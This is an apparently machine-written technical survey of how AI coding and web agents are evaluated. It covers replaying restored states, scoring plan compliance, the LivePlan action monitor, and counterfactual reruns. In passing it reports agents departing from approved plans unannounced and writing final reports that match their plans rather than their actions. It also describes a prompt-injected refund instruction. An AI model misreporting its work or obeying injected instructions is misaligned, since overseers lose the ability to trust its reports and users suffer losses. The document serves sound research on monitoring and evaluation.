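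The restored copies differed from the live run because the snapshot did not save the run's position in the random sequence. If the live run had used twelve random numbers by the time of the snapshot, its next tool call used the thirteenth, while every restored copy started again from the first. The copies agreed with one another because they all restarted at the same point. Re-executing the recorded steps used up the same twelve numbers, so it caused no difference. Saving the position with the snapshot also removed every difference.

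The restored copies resembled the live run little more than unrelated runs would have. At a failure rate of 5 percent, two independent runs match on any one call with probability 0.905 (0.95² + 0.05²), and on seven calls in a row with probability of about 0.50 (0.905⁷). Using the actual lengths of the continuations, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that unrelated random sequences would have differed in about 45 percent of states at the lower failure rate and 84 percent at the higher one, compared with the 38 and 83 percent observed.

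They disclose that they added the version with separate seeds after seeing the results of a version with one seed for all states, and made it the primary result after seeing both. The single seed had given 18 and 24 diverging states, but only four distinct live runs among the 24 states. Choosing the primary result afterward is less reason for doubt here than it would normally be, because both versions show the fault and saving one missing piece of information repaired it completely.

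None of the differences changed the final grade, because the program retried its calls until they succeeded. A researcher who compared only outcomes would have judged the restoration perfect. The experiment cannot show whether such differences would change a language model's behavior. They plausibly could, because a worker whose first test run crashes may decide to skip the test.

The snapshots in this experiment contained only the fields that the developers had chosen to save. A copy of a process's entire memory, like those DeltaBox makes, should include the current position in any random sequence that the program keeps there, but not randomness that it requests from the operating system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a different fault in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. When they restored its database by copying files, the program kept using a version it held in memory and showed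 no error message. They noticed only because they were comparing the restored state with the saved one.

### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers who explain an agent's behavior by rerunning it should publish a *replay certificate*, a measured rate of agreement between a reference run and continuations produced from the restored state by a fixed procedure. The researchers set the required rate or margin in advance. The reference must be executed separately, either as the live run or as one rebuilt by re-executing the steps, because the experiment showed that agreement among restored copies is not enough. The certificate should also count failed restoration attempts.

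How closely a restored worker must match the reference depends on the claim the certificate is meant to support. A claim about what a particular worker would have done at a given moment requires exact replay, in which the restored run repeats the reference in every detail when the random numbers are the same. A claim about how often such a worker reproduces the bug under one plan or another requires only that restored and live workers reproduce it equally often, within the chosen margin. Exact replay may be unavailable with a hosted model, because the same request can return different text. If so, a certificate can support only the second kind of claim.

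They want this evidence because labels based on finished transcripts can reflect how someone built the test. In one collection of attacks on agents, 84.6 percent of the labeled task pairs delivered the malicious text in a response from an online service. Attacks delivered that way accounted for 84.9 percent of the unsafe runs, nearly the same share, so that figure doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to them.

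The proposal has seen little use so far. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no replay certificate in any of the rerun methods they discuss, and they describe their own measurements as cautionary examples that do not apply the full standard. They also had two AI coders examine notes on 41 papers about agent failures. One coder found one paper that restored an intermediate running state and continued the same agent, and the other found three. The coders saw only summaries, so the true number may be higher.

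A certificate also covers only what the researchers compared. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld runs. Their strictest check required the same printed output, the same database changes, and the same verdict and test counts from the benchmark's grader. Under the declared settings, 42 runs passed, and 68 passed when Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every step. Much of this gap was superficial. In 25 runs, the replay had stopped at a difference in text about when login tokens expire, and in 24 of those the databases and the verdict matched once the remaining code was executed. In four other runs, the databases differed.

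Two restored states could also pass the strict check without being equivalent. In one run that passed under both procedures, the agent had logged in 20 times. With the constant resets, every login produced the same token, while without them each login produced a different one. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first. The first token still worked in the state with 20 tokens, but in the other state logging out had canceled it, so the service refused it. This shows that a restored state can be good enough for one continuation and not for another, but Liu and Lu selected the case to explain a mechanism, so it doesn't show how often such differences matter.

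### A repeat without memory of the first attempt

Restoring the worker's state lets the operator run a second attempt that the first has not influenced, which the northern managers cannot give a researcher. Running a model does not ordinarily change its trained parameters, so the worker carries nothing over from the first attempt once its context window and files are back as they were. The operator can also start fifty copies from the same moment and give half of them a plan without the reproduction step.

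This advantage depends on restoring everything that could hold information from an earlier run. Dong and colleagues note that DeltaBox does not checkpoint files outside the task's repository, and that copies on one virtual machine share those files. If one copy of the worker leaves notes there, the next can read them. An outside service that stores facts about past jobs would create the same problem.

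The restart itself may also affect the worker, for instance by dropping a network connection. Canale and Soulis control for this with a placebo rerun, in which they restore the state, carry out the worker's original action and let the worker continue. Any effect of restarting then appears in both the placebo rerun and the rerun it is compared with.

### Outside effects, changed websites and retired models

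Restoring a sandbox to an earlier checkpoint cannot undo what the system has already released to the outside world, such as an e-mail. *ACRFence* (2026) relates this to the output commit problem in computer science. Repeating the action may make things worse. A payment service, for example, can guard against accidental duplicates by ignoring requests it has already handled, but a restored agent may word its request differently, so that the service treats it as new. In the experiments *ACRFence* reports, restored agents did produce different tool calls, which got past such protections. The paper proposes that a second language model compare calls by their meaning before any irreversible action.

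Dong and colleagues distinguish requests that are safe to repeat, such as downloading a package, from operations that change a remote system, such as writing to its database. Repeating the second kind safely requires the remote service to cooperate, for example by delaying the change until the experiment ends or by supplying an action that reverses it. Many researchers avoid the problem by simulating the tools. Shah excludes real tools with side effects from his method, and the refunds in *ReplayRCA* go to invented customers. Reruns are therefore most useful for work whose consequences stay inside a sandbox, such as repairing code, and are much harder to apply to a worker that negotiates with suppliers.

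The outside world can also change before the rerun. If the worker read a web page about the faulty function in March and the page's owner rewrote it in May, a rerun in June may differ from the original for that reason alone. *Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter freezes the environment or defines how the tools respond. A replay can use the March version of a page only if someone saved it. Alternatively, the operator can run both the original and the altered plan in June. The new page then affects both groups, so the comparison is fair, but it shows how the worker depends on its plan under June's conditions, and that may have been different in March.

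Providers eventually withdraw old versions of hosted models, and this is harder to work around. The log remains, so a researcher can still judge whether the actions matched the plan, and can often re-execute them. Liu and Lu, for example, replayed AppWorld runs from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o without using any model. A rerun, however, needs the model that made the decisions. A newer model is in effect a different worker, and it may not support the old settings. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models no longer support the manual form of extended thinking, so an operator cannot use them to repeat a run that used it.

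Open-weight models avoid this difficulty, because anyone with the parameters and suitable hardware can keep running them. Canale and Soulis took 66 percent of their final test items from runs by two small open-weight models, partly to keep the continuations reproducible. Operators who rely on a hosted model cannot keep a copy. To find out whether a worker's actions depended on its plan, they have to do the counterfactual reruns before the provider withdraws the model.

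## Scoring recorded runs against the plan, and varying the plan

Researchers can test match and dependence without restoring a worker to the middle of a run. They score recorded runs against the plan, then start new runs from the beginning under different plans, which is the simplest kind of counterfactual rerun. Liu and colleagues did both in *From Plan to Action*, the source of the four-step plan in the first section. They collected 21,120 runs of the programming agent SWE-agent with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real bug reports from software projects.

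The standard plan consists of those four steps, which Liu and colleagues call navigation, reproduction, patch and validation. In seven other settings, they removed the plan, dropped reproduction, dropped validation, added runs of the project's existing tests, added a closing summary, moved reproduction after the patch, or repeated the standard plan every five steps.

### From actions to phases

A log lists actions such as opening a file, while the plan consists of broad phases. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that assigns each action to a phase. Inspecting files counts as navigation, and editing the application counts as a patch. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it. Running the project's existing tests counts as regression testing, which is not part of the standard plan.

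The worker in the first section opened some files, edited a function and then ran a new test. The program would label these actions navigation, patch and validation, even if the new test would also have passed on the old code. The labels describe the kind of action and its position in the run, not whether the action served its purpose.

To check the program, two of the researchers labeled 320 actions by hand without seeing its labels. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.99 across the two people and the program. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. However, the sample probably contained few hard cases. Liu and colleagues selected the first action of each of the four phases in 20 runs per model. With four models, that gives 320 actions only if every sampled run contained all four phases.

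### Three scores and their average

Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, *m* the number of phases in it, and *O* the set of phases observed in the run. Liu and colleagues define three scores and take their geometric mean:

phase compliance = |Φ ∩ *O*| / *m*

order compliance = *k* / *m*

phase fidelity = *m* / |Φ ∪ *O*|

plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

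Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that occur at all. Phase fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that are not in the plan. To find *k*, the program lists the step at which each planned phase first occurs, in the order of the plan, and finds the longest series of increasing step numbers in that list, skipping any that do not fit. Returning to a phase later does not lower the score, so an agent that patches, validates, patches again and validates again can still score 1.

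In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the agent worked on a reproduction test in steps 1 to 4, navigated in steps 5 to 7, first tried to patch at step 8 and first validated at step 10. The plan's order was navigation, reproduction, patching and validation, so the first occurrences in that order are steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing series has three numbers (1, 8, 10), so order compliance is 3/4. The phase and fidelity scores are both 1, and the overall score is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91. In another example, the agent navigated, patched and submitted, which gives 0.5 for phases, 0.5 for order, 1 for fidelity and about 0.63 overall.

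| Run under the standard plan | Phase | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four, plus existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| All four, reproduction before navigation | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| No reproduction (the worker in the first section) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Navigation and patch only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.63 |

The formulas penalize a skipped phase twice, because a phase that never occurs cannot contribute to *k* either. If order compliance counted only the phases that occurred, the run with navigation and patch alone would score 0.79 instead of 0.63. Skipping reproduction therefore lowers the score more than doing it too early. In the second section, by contrast, a late approval lowered the fitness score for purchases more than a missing one. Researchers should report the separate scores as well, because the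 overall score depends on how the formula treats skipped and mistimed steps.

### How closely four models followed the standard plan

The models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but also ran many of the project's existing tests, which lowered its fidelity. GPT-5 mini also ran existing tests and usually skipped the reproduction phase. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan's phases, with a fidelity of 0.99, but it often omitted phases or took them out of order. DeepSeek-R1 complied with the plan least.

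Successful runs of Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 had significantly higher compliance than failed ones. The difference was not significant for DeepSeek-V3 (*p* = 0.60) or for GPT-5 mini, whose failed runs scored slightly higher (*p* = 0.285).

The labeling rules don't use the outcome, so knowing whether a run succeeded cannot bias its score the way it biased the memories of Staw's students. But a run that breaks down early never reaches validation, so its failure lowers its score. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, for example, DeepSeek-R1's failed runs covered 28 percent of the planned phases on average, compared with 61 percent for its successful runs. Difficulty can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones, which it was also less likely to fix. Researchers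 therefore have to vary the plan to find out what it contributes.

### Taking the plan away

In the setting without a plan, the agent's only instruction was to make the changes that the bug report required. Most Devstral-small runs still went through navigation, reproduction, patch and validation in order, with other actions in between. GPT-5 mini followed part of this sequence, often without reproduction. These runs fully or partly matched the standard plan without depending on it, probably because of habits from training. Good compliance under the standard plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan guided these two models.

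The DeepSeek models, by contrast, mostly went straight from navigation to patching when they didn't have the plan, and they solved substantially fewer bugs. DeepSeek-R1's success fell most, although it had complied least when given the plan, so it depended on the plan without following it closely. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan helped focus the model's reasoning even when the model skipped some phases, and that without the plan the model stopped too early.

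Removing the plan also helped on some bugs. Across the four models, the agents solved 96 bugs without a plan that they had failed to solve with one. Only 31 remained after Liu and colleagues excluded bugs whose outcome varied between repeated runs. They read the runs and found a common cause. Under the standard plan, the agent had written an incorrect reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. It may have diagnosed the bug without a test or recalled the published fix from its training data.

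### Cutting, extending, reordering and repeating the plan

When the plan omitted only the reproduction step, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced some bugs, but less consistently than with no plan. Both models also solved notably fewer bugs with this plan. They may have treated the detailed plan as complete, which would make them less likely to reproduce bugs than if they had no instructions. For these models, removing the whole plan is therefore a poor test of whether one line in it matters.

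Dropping the validation phase from the plan hurt GPT-5 mini badly, because the model relied on that phase to find and repair wrong patches. The change hardly affected DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation when it had no plan. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan can do more harm than no plan.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 are hard to interpret. On 349 bugs in the setting without reproduction, the model wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness could not execute, until the run ended. It did the same on 413 bugs when the only change was to ask for a closing summary. Changing the plan evidently disrupted the model's tool use, so its low scores in these settings are weak evidence of whether it was following the plan. Liu and colleagues give no such count for the runs without a plan, where some of the model's large drop in score may have the same cause. DeepSeek-V3,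 for which they report no such failures, also did worse without the plan, even though it had only partly followed the plan when given one.

Adding steps to the plan mattered less when a model already took those steps. Liu and colleagues told the agents to run the existing tests before navigating and again after validating. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which ran those tests anyway, lost little performance. DeepSeek-V3 lost more, probably because long test output early in the run led it to work on setting up the test environment instead of fixing the bug. The closing summary had little effect on any model except DeepSeek-R1.

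When the plan moved reproduction after the patch, Devstral-small kept its habit of reproducing bugs first. DeepSeek-V3, which seldom reproduced bugs anyway, often went straight from navigation to the patch, as the new plan required, and solved 196 bugs instead of 191. The gain disappeared among bugs with stable outcomes. The compliance scores for this plan may be unreliable, because the labeling program counts any new test after the first edit as validation. Unless Liu and colleagues adapted that rule, an agent that followed the reordered plan would appear to have skipped reproduction.

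Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved success for all four models. It raised compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and left the other models' compliance about the same. This fits the idea that a plan loses influence as other text accumulates in the context window. However, none of the settings inserted an unrelated message at the same intervals, so the interruption itself may have contributed.

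### Plans that the agents write themselves

Models may know the standard repair plan from training. Oota and colleagues instead examined plans that agents declare for each task, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks were doing household chores in a simulated, text-based home (ALFWorld), using websites (Mind2Web and WebArena), and fixing the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. In the first test, the model's prompt included its own plan, but nothing forced the model to follow it.

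A rule-based program then checked whether the agent had carried out every step it could score, in the declared order. In one example, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent visited two countertops before it found the mug, then did the rest in order. The program allows extra actions, so the extra visit did not count against the agent. If a single step had been missing or out of place, the program would have marked the whole run as failing to keep the order, whereas Liu and colleagues' formulas give partial credit.

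The table shows how often each model kept its declared order, then how many tasks it solved under four conditions. The last two columns concern separate programs that enforce a plan. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark and model | Order kept | Solved, no plan | Solved, plan in prompt | Solved, fixed plan enforced | Solved, best enforced mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 91.8 |
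| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 79.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4 | 21.5 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 60.0 |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Mind2Web, Gemma-4 | 28.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4 | 12.1 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 |
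| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 58.0 |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 57.7 |
| WebArena, Gemma-4 | 61.4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 37.8 |

The models kept to their declared order in 12.1 to 44.6 percent of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, and in 42.2 to 67.9 percent on WebArena. The abstract of Oota and colleagues' paper gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for the first three benchmarks, which excludes Gemma-4's result on SWE-bench. The body of the paper gives 65.6 to 69.1 percent for WebArena, which conflicts with its results for individual models.

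Agents kept the order of longer plans less often. On SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 kept it in 22.3 percent of plans with four or five steps, 13.6 percent of those with six or seven, and 3.6 percent of those with more than ten. An all-or-nothing score would fall with length even if the agent were equally reliable at every step. An agent that keeps each step with probability 0.8, independently, keeps all of a five-step plan 33 percent of the time and all of a ten-step plan 11 percent of the time. If 4.5 and 6.5 steps are typical of the two shorter groups, a constant rate per step would give about 11 percent for Qwen3.6's plans of six or seven steps, slightly below the actual 13.6 percent. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4's rate fell from 49.6 to 4.8 percent between the same two groups, where a constant rate would give about 36 percent. Of these two drops, only Gemma-4's suggests that the agent became less reliable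 per step as plans grew longer, and its longer plans may have belonged to harder tasks.

The percentages are also less exact than they look. Oota and colleagues had two people judge 100 ALFWorld runs. The two agreed on 71 of them, for a kappa of 0.35. The program's kappas with the two people were 0.31 and 0.34, so its agreement with them was about as low as their agreement with each other. Deciding whether a whole run preserved a freely worded plan is much harder than deciding whether one command inspects a file or edits it.

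### Enforcing the order

For comparison, Oota and colleagues built programs that carry out plans in four modes. In the *predefined* mode, the program writes a complete plan and follows it without revising it. In the *sequential* mode, it carries out one step at a time and revises the remaining steps as needed. In the *hierarchical* mode, an orchestrator divides the task among workers. In the *search* mode, the program writes up to four plans, tries each from a fresh start, and keeps the run that a judging model rates highest.

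Under these programs the declared order holds by construction, so Oota and colleagues did not score their runs for it.

With a plan in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4 solved 48.0 percent of tasks on ALFWorld and 36.0 percent on SWE-bench. The best enforced mode raised these figures to 91.8 and 44.2 percent. Oota and colleagues identified the best mode by trying all four on every task. When DeepSeek-V4 chose a mode for each task itself, it solved 72.1 percent on ALFWorld and 41.5 percent on SWE-bench.

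Enforcing a plan's order accounts for only part of these gains. The search mode, which was best for DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, also gets several attempts at each task. Extra attempts alone do not explain its lead, since three ordinary runs with the same judge choosing among them reached only 52.6 percent. But the search mode changes how the agent explores as well as whether it keeps to a plan. The predefined mode isolates enforcement better because it makes one attempt and never revises. Compared with a plan in the prompt, it raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate by less than eight percentage points on ALFWorld and lowered it by ten on WebArena. Gemma-4 gained far more on ALFWorld, rising from 15.3 to 51.5 percent.

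A run can also follow the plan's order without finishing the plan. On SWE-bench, the predefined mode completed about 30 percent of the planned units with DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 before it ran out of its allotted steps, and it finished the whole plan in only 1 percent of runs. It still solved 37.2 percent of the bugs with DeepSeek-V4, so completing every planned unit is evidently not necessary for success on tasks like these.

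### Departures that help and departures that harm

A low compliance score does not show whether the agent made a mistake. GPT-5 mini tends to skip reproduction on easy bugs, which looks like sensible adaptation because the step is less useful there. Skipping validation before submitting a patch is harder to justify, since the agent cannot know that the patch works. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal for monitoring and training, not as a quantity to maximize.

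*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, describes LivePlan, a monitoring program that applies this distinction. LivePlan checks each proposed action before the harness carries it out, and blocks it if the agent is about to patch before locating the bug, finish without a patch, submit without validating, or repeat itself in a loop. If the agent only spends a long time in one phase or returns to a file, LivePlan lets the action proceed and adds advice to the context. Long navigation may waste time, or a bug that spans several files may require it.

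With LivePlan, agents complied more with the plan and solved more bugs. DeepSeek-V3's success on the Python bugs in SWE-bench Pro rose from 21.8 to 34.1 percent. Much of the gain probably came from the content of the advice, which a stronger model wrote for the particular bug, since the same monitoring with only standard messages raised success to 25.0 percent. When a stronger model instead read a finished run and wrote a new plan for a second attempt, DeepSeek-V3 solved only 18.8 percent, fewer than without help. Following a bad plan closely can be worse than departing from it. In one failed run with a different model, the new plan directed the agent to a file that did not exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for it.

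Users seem to notice departures from a plan far more often than rigidity. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users report when they delegate work, found departures from the expected or agreed course in 11.5 percent of reports and failure to adapt to changed circumstances in 0.5 percent. These figures do not measure how often either occurs, because a user can easily see a departure from an approved plan, whereas an agent that follows an outdated plan may look obedient. But an unannounced departure causes a problem even when it improves the result, because the user can no longer rely on the approved plan to predict what the agent will do.

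### Scoring a plan that changes

Some agents revise their plans openly, so researchers have to decide which version to score the run against. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, use language models as judges to compare actions with "each planned (or replanned) step". A separate judge rates the quality of the plan, including whether a revision deals with the event that prompted it. Oota and colleagues similarly instruct their judging model to use the plan in force at the time and not to penalize valid revisions.

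Scoring only against the current version of the plan makes high adherence easy to achieve, since an agent that rewrites its plan before every action would never depart from it. Oota and colleagues' sequential mode, which revises as it goes, completed 100 percent of its planned units on ALFWorld with all three models but solved only 55 to 66 percent of the tasks. A researcher who wants to know whether the original plan predicted the agent's behavior should also score the run against that plan and report how often the agent revised it. The log shows when each revision occurred, which matters because a revision written before the new action can guide it, while one written afterward is closer to the retrospective accounts that managers give.

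An agent may also have more than one plan at the same time. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used programming agents on their own projects. In 535 sessions, the agent had both a formal task list and plans in ordinary prose. The two agreed poorly, with an average F1 score of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. The task lists usually came early and followed the user's request, while the prose plans came after the agent had read code and covered the next few steps. An agent could keep to either plan and depart from the other. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pooled them and measured divergence as

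divergence = 1 − LCS / |*P*|

where |*P*| is the number of planned steps and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of them that appears in the log in the same order, with gaps allowed. They first reduced every step and action to one of six types, such as reading, writing or executing. Suppose the plan for the worker in the first section becomes read, execute, write, execute, and its log becomes read, write, execute. The longest shared sequence has three steps, so divergence is 1/4. With so few types, however, a log of a hundred actions will contain most short plans by chance, and low divergence in a long session is weak evidence of a match.

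The same study shows why researchers should score the log rather than the agent's final report. The more an agent's actions diverged from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions.

### Other tasks and other models

Software repair is unusually easy to score because its phases are distinct, the agent's commands reveal most of them, and tests show whether the patch works. Liu and colleagues argue that their formulas would work in other fields, such as research that moves from observation to hypothesis to experiment, once someone defines the phases and a way to recognize them. Recognizing when an agent forms a hypothesis would probably be harder than recognizing when it edits a file, and the 0.99 agreement does not show how accurately it could be done.

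Even within programming, compliance varied with the tasks. It fell by 13 percent on average, across the models and plan settings, on SWE-bench Pro, whose bugs are harder and less likely to appear in training data. The agents often went back and forth between navigation and patching without reaching validation. This result comes from only 31 bugs, which Liu and colleagues chose from 266 because at least one model had solved them under the standard plan. That choice favors the standard plan when comparing success rates, since models might have solved some of the excluded bugs under another plan.

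Many logs contain no plan to score. Jia and colleagues could judge adherence in only one of their three datasets, because the agents in the other two did not record explicit planning steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could measure divergence in 2,646 of the 5,851 developers' sessions. The measured rates may not apply to agents that don't state their plans, since those agents may behave differently.

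Most of the models that Liu and colleagues and Oota and colleagues tested were small or inexpensive, and neither study included the most capable models available by late 2026. Stronger models might follow long plans more closely, or they might depart from them more often because they recognize more unnecessary steps. Compliance rates already differ so much between models that one model's rate is a poor guide to another's. To find out whether their own agent follows its plans, developers will need to score its runs on their own tasks and compare them with runs in which it had no plan.

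## Changing one element of a recorded run

New runs under a different plan show the plan's average effect, but little about one decision in one run. Suppose the worker from the first section spends eight steps opening files and reading error messages, then edits a function at step 9 without first reproducing the bug. By then the plan is far back in its context window. To find out whether the plan could still have affected that edit, an operator has to restore the worker to its state just before step 9 and change something there.

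### The procedure and its notation

The operator first decides what to count, in this case whether the worker runs a new test before its first edit, which a program can check from the log. She then restores the files, running processes and history as they stood before step 9. She changes one thing, for instance by adding a message that restates the plan, and lets the same model continue with the same settings. She does this perhaps fifty times, makes fifty more reruns from the same point with nothing changed, and compares how often the worker runs a new test first in each set.

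Without the placebo reruns, she could compare the altered reruns only with the recorded run, which is a single sample. If a restarted worker would write the test half the time anyway, a rerun in which it does so doesn't show that the restated plan helped.

Shah gives this procedure a notation. He writes a run, or trajectory, as

τ = [*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), (*a*₂, *o*₂), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*]

where *a*ₖ is the action at step *k*, *o*ₖ is the result that the tool returns, and *y* is a score between 0 and 1 for the outcome. The model draws each action from a probability distribution π that depends on the state *s*ₖ from which it decides:

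*a*ₖ ~ π(· | *s*ₖ)

An intervention, written do(·), sets one of these elements, and the model then generates the rest of the run. Because that generation is random, the result is a distribution of outcomes, P(*y* | do), rather than a single alternative run. Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, offers five interventions.

| Intervention at step *k* | What the operator changes | Example with the worker |
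|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing; the model draws its action again | The worker decides again whether to edit |
| Action | The action itself | The worker runs a new test instead of editing |
| Observation | The result of a tool call | A search returns a second function that might contain the bug |
| Context | The history | A new message restates the plan |
| Policy | The model, from step *k* onward | A stronger model finishes the repair |

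The right placebo depends on the intervention. If the operator restates the plan before the worker's decision at step 9, the worker should also make that decision again in the placebo reruns, which is Shah's resampling. If the operator instead forces the worker to run a test at step 9, the placebo should force the original edit. Otherwise the two groups would differ both in what the worker did at step 9 and in who chose it.

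### Why harmless early steps look causal

An operator often knows that a run went badly but not which step to change. Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call caused the loss, but it followed mechanically from the decision one step earlier. Asking a language model to identify the responsible step from the transcript works poorly. Shah puts the best accuracy at about 14 percent on Who&When, a collection of failed runs with labeled causes.

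An alternative is to resample each step in turn. For each step *k*, the tool keeps all earlier actions as recorded, has the model decide again at *k* and continue from there, and repeats this many times. If the failure becomes less common, the decision at *k* seems to have mattered. But the model also makes every later decision again, so the effect of a later decision can be wrongly attributed to step *k*.

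Suppose a worker opens a file, decides whether to write a test, and then writes its report. It omits the test 80 percent of the time, whichever file it opens, and it omitted the test in the recorded run. Resampling the decision about the test lowers the rate of omission from 100 to 80 percent. Resampling the choice of file also lowers it to 80 percent, because the worker then makes the decision about the test again. The two steps have the same measured effect, although the choice of file has no influence on whether the worker writes the test. Resampling the report leaves the rate at 100 percent, because the worker has already omitted the test by then.

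Shah therefore looks for the *point of commitment*, the latest step whose measured effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After that step, deciding again no longer rescues the run. In the invented run, the rule correctly picks the decision about the test. But the result can depend on the number of reruns. If there are few, the interval for a small but real late effect will include zero, and the rule will pick a step that is too early. A very large number of reruns may lead it to pick a late step where deciding again rescues the run one time in a hundred.

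A placebo that keeps the original action is another way to handle the same difficulty. In the invented run, keeping the original choice of file and letting the worker decide everything afterward gives an omission rate of 80 percent. Resampling that choice gives the same rate, so its estimated effect is zero. Keeping the original decision about the test gives an omission rate of 100 percent, compared with 80 percent when the worker decides again, so this decision has an effect of 20 percentage points.

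### Failures with two causes

Some failures need two mistakes. A wrong patch may reach the user only if the worker skips both the reproduction test and the final check, because either would have exposed the error. If the operator corrects only one omission, the failure disappears, so each omission appears to account for the whole failure. The two effects then add up to about twice the effect of correcting both.

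Shah divides responsibility for the failure among the steps using Shapley values, a game theory method for sharing a joint result among contributors. The tool goes through the steps in a random order, fixing each one at its recorded action and rerunning the model for the steps not yet fixed. It measures how much the probability of failure rises with each fixed step. A step's Shapley value is its average rise over many orders, and the values of all steps add up to the total effect.

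To check the method, Shah built an artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and a third step is irrelevant. His exact figure for the total effect implies that each of the two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the program draws it again. The probability of failure is then 0.09 (0.3²) with neither step fixed at its bad value, 0.30 with one fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Fixing the first step adds 0.21 if it is fixed before the second (0.30 − 0.09) and 0.70 if it is fixed after (1 − 0.30). The average is 0.455, and by symmetry the second step has the same value. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third. Resampling one step at a time would give 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61, far more than the true total of 0.91.

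A second artificial model had three steps with a decisive one in the middle, and the point-of-commitment rule found it. Shah validated his methods only on such models, where he had planted the causes. These tests show that the calculations are correct, but not that the methods find the right step in a real agent's run, which may have dozens of steps and no known answer. The Shapley calculation also holds some later actions fixed while earlier ones change. For a real worker, that could mean forcing it to edit a file it never opened in the changed run.

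### Scoring a repair against a placebo

Canale and Soulis tested counterfactual reruns on failures of actual language models in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark set in a simulated back office. In the part that covers finished runs, a second model, the diagnoser, reads a complete failed run. It is told that the run failed but not why, and it must name one step *t* and one replacement action *a*′. The benchmark restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original worker continue from there five times. A program then checks the final state of the shop's records, including refund amounts to the cent. To keep the diagnoser from passing advice to the worker, the benchmark discards or shortens the free text in the replacement action.

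The score, which Canale and Soulis call *causal repair*, is

ρ̂(*t*, *a*′) = (1/*K*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*K*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ)

where *K* is the number of continuations and *Y*ⱼ is 1 if continuation *j* succeeds and 0 if it fails. The second term is the placebo, which uses the worker's original action *a*ₜ. Subtracting it removes the successes that the worker would have had without help, along with any effect of the restart.

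When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps and kept the original action, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded, so a diagnoser judged on raw success would have received credit for changing nothing. Subtracting the placebo result brought the score for these restarts to −0.6 points. Yet the benchmark includes only persistent failures. The workers had failed each task in at least two of three new attempts, and restarts from the first irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, had succeeded at most 20 percent of the time and 3.5 percent on average. The chance of recovery can evidently vary a good deal within a run, so the placebo has to start from the same step as the repair.

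Sixty-two failures passed these tests. The best of 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from 40 to 63, and the lowest scored +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results do not support a ranking. The models from Anthropic also ran below their highest reasoning effort. One of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, gained 15.2 points when Canale and Soulis raised its effort.

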